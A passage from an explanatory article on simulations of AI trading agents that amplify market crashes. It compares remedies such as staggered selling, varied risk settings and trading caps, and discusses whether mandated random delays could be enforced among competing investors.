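| Cap agents' trading at 10% of daily volume once it passes 20% | −35% | 0.00 points |
| All three together | −63% | +0.36 points |
| Add strong random noise to agents' views | +12% | −2.26 points |

The combination reduced the worst falls by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, including some in which each sale moved the price as much as the one before. Its effect on clients' returns varied much more, and Kohli concludes only that the combination had no measurable cost to them.

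The three changes work well together because the first two make the cap less necessary. The cap restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when trades were also spread out and rules varied. A tighter cap alone reduced the worst falls by 59%, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days.

Random noise failed because it made agents disagree about which shares to buy without changing the risk rules that made them all sell. It also made them trade for reasons unrelated to the shares, so portfolios turned over about 11 times a year instead of about once, and the trading costs reduced clients' returns. Randomness therefore has to act on whatever makes agents sell together.

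The best remedy also depends on the rule the agents follow. Kohli tested markets where every agent cut its holdings when volatility rose, and others where every agent cut them after its client had lost 15%.

| Rule that triggers selling | Effect of varied settings | Effect of trading over five days |
|---|---|---|
| High volatility | −65% | −19% |
| A 15% loss | −8%, not statistically significant | −34% |

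This is the opposite of what Kohli's simplified theory suggested. The theory covers only volatility the agents cause themselves, which slower trading would reduce. In the full simulation, most volatility came from the market, so agents saw it however slowly they traded. Some clients held more shares than others, so their losses already reached the 15% threshold at different times, and varying the threshold added little. But each agent sold half of its client's shares on reaching the threshold, so spreading out those large sales helped.

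Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash gives a less certain result. Agents managing 10% of the market deepened the crash by 8.6 percentage points without the three changes and by 2.5 (±2.6) with them. When every AI provider received the same false information, the changes reduced the largest fall from 1.22% to 0.64%. They made agents slower and less uniform in acting on the false information, but no better at recognizing that it was false.

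### When acting first pays

An agent that skips its delay in a falling market can gain a lot of money, while a driver who cancels a charger's delay gains only a few minutes. Suppose 399 agents spread their sales over 240 seconds and one sells its 300 shares immediately at close to $100. It receives about $1,900 more than each agent that sells after the price has settled at $93.75. The early sale lowers the price by only about 12 cents, so its owner has little reason to worry about the harm.

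Every other owner has the same reason to skip the delay. If all 400 agents skipped it, the price would collapse, as it did with stop-loss orders, and nearly all the owners would be worse off than if they had waited. If the news is false, spreading sales over 600 seconds reduces the reward for selling first to about $750, because the price falls less. If the news is true and the company is worth less, the price will fall anyway, and an agent that sells before other traders react avoids the full loss.

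A network client that ignores backoff may also get an answer sooner. But the server's operator can block a client that sends too many requests, and one company often controls all the clients and wants them all to work. Unrelated investors have no such common interest, so voluntary jitter is much less likely to last among them.

Kohli's results do not show whether investors would accept slower trading. Clients as a group did better when agents spread their trades over five days, because the agents' sales moved the price less. Kohli did not test how much one client would gain by selling at once while the others waited. The simulation also leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' sales. If such traders knew that a fleet would be selling for five days, they could sell first and buy back at a lower price.

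A broker could enforce a random delay because it controls when customers' orders reach the market. Traders can shorten a random delay on an exchange by sending duplicate orders, but a broker could prevent this by treating all orders from one account as a single order. A broker that imposed a delay would risk losing customers to rivals that didn't. The British charger rule avoids this problem by applying to every manufacturer, and a financial regulator could similarly require a delay at every broker that admits AI agents.

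The delay would help even without full compliance. Suppose 100 of the 400 agents sell over 240 seconds while the other 300 spread their sales over 600 seconds. Together they sell 275 shares a second at first, for a discount of about $3.44. That is worse than the $2.50 with full compliance but much better than $6.25. Wang and Saxena's market would be a good place to test this. Some agents could skip the delay, and the test could measure how much they gain and how many must skip it before the crashes return.
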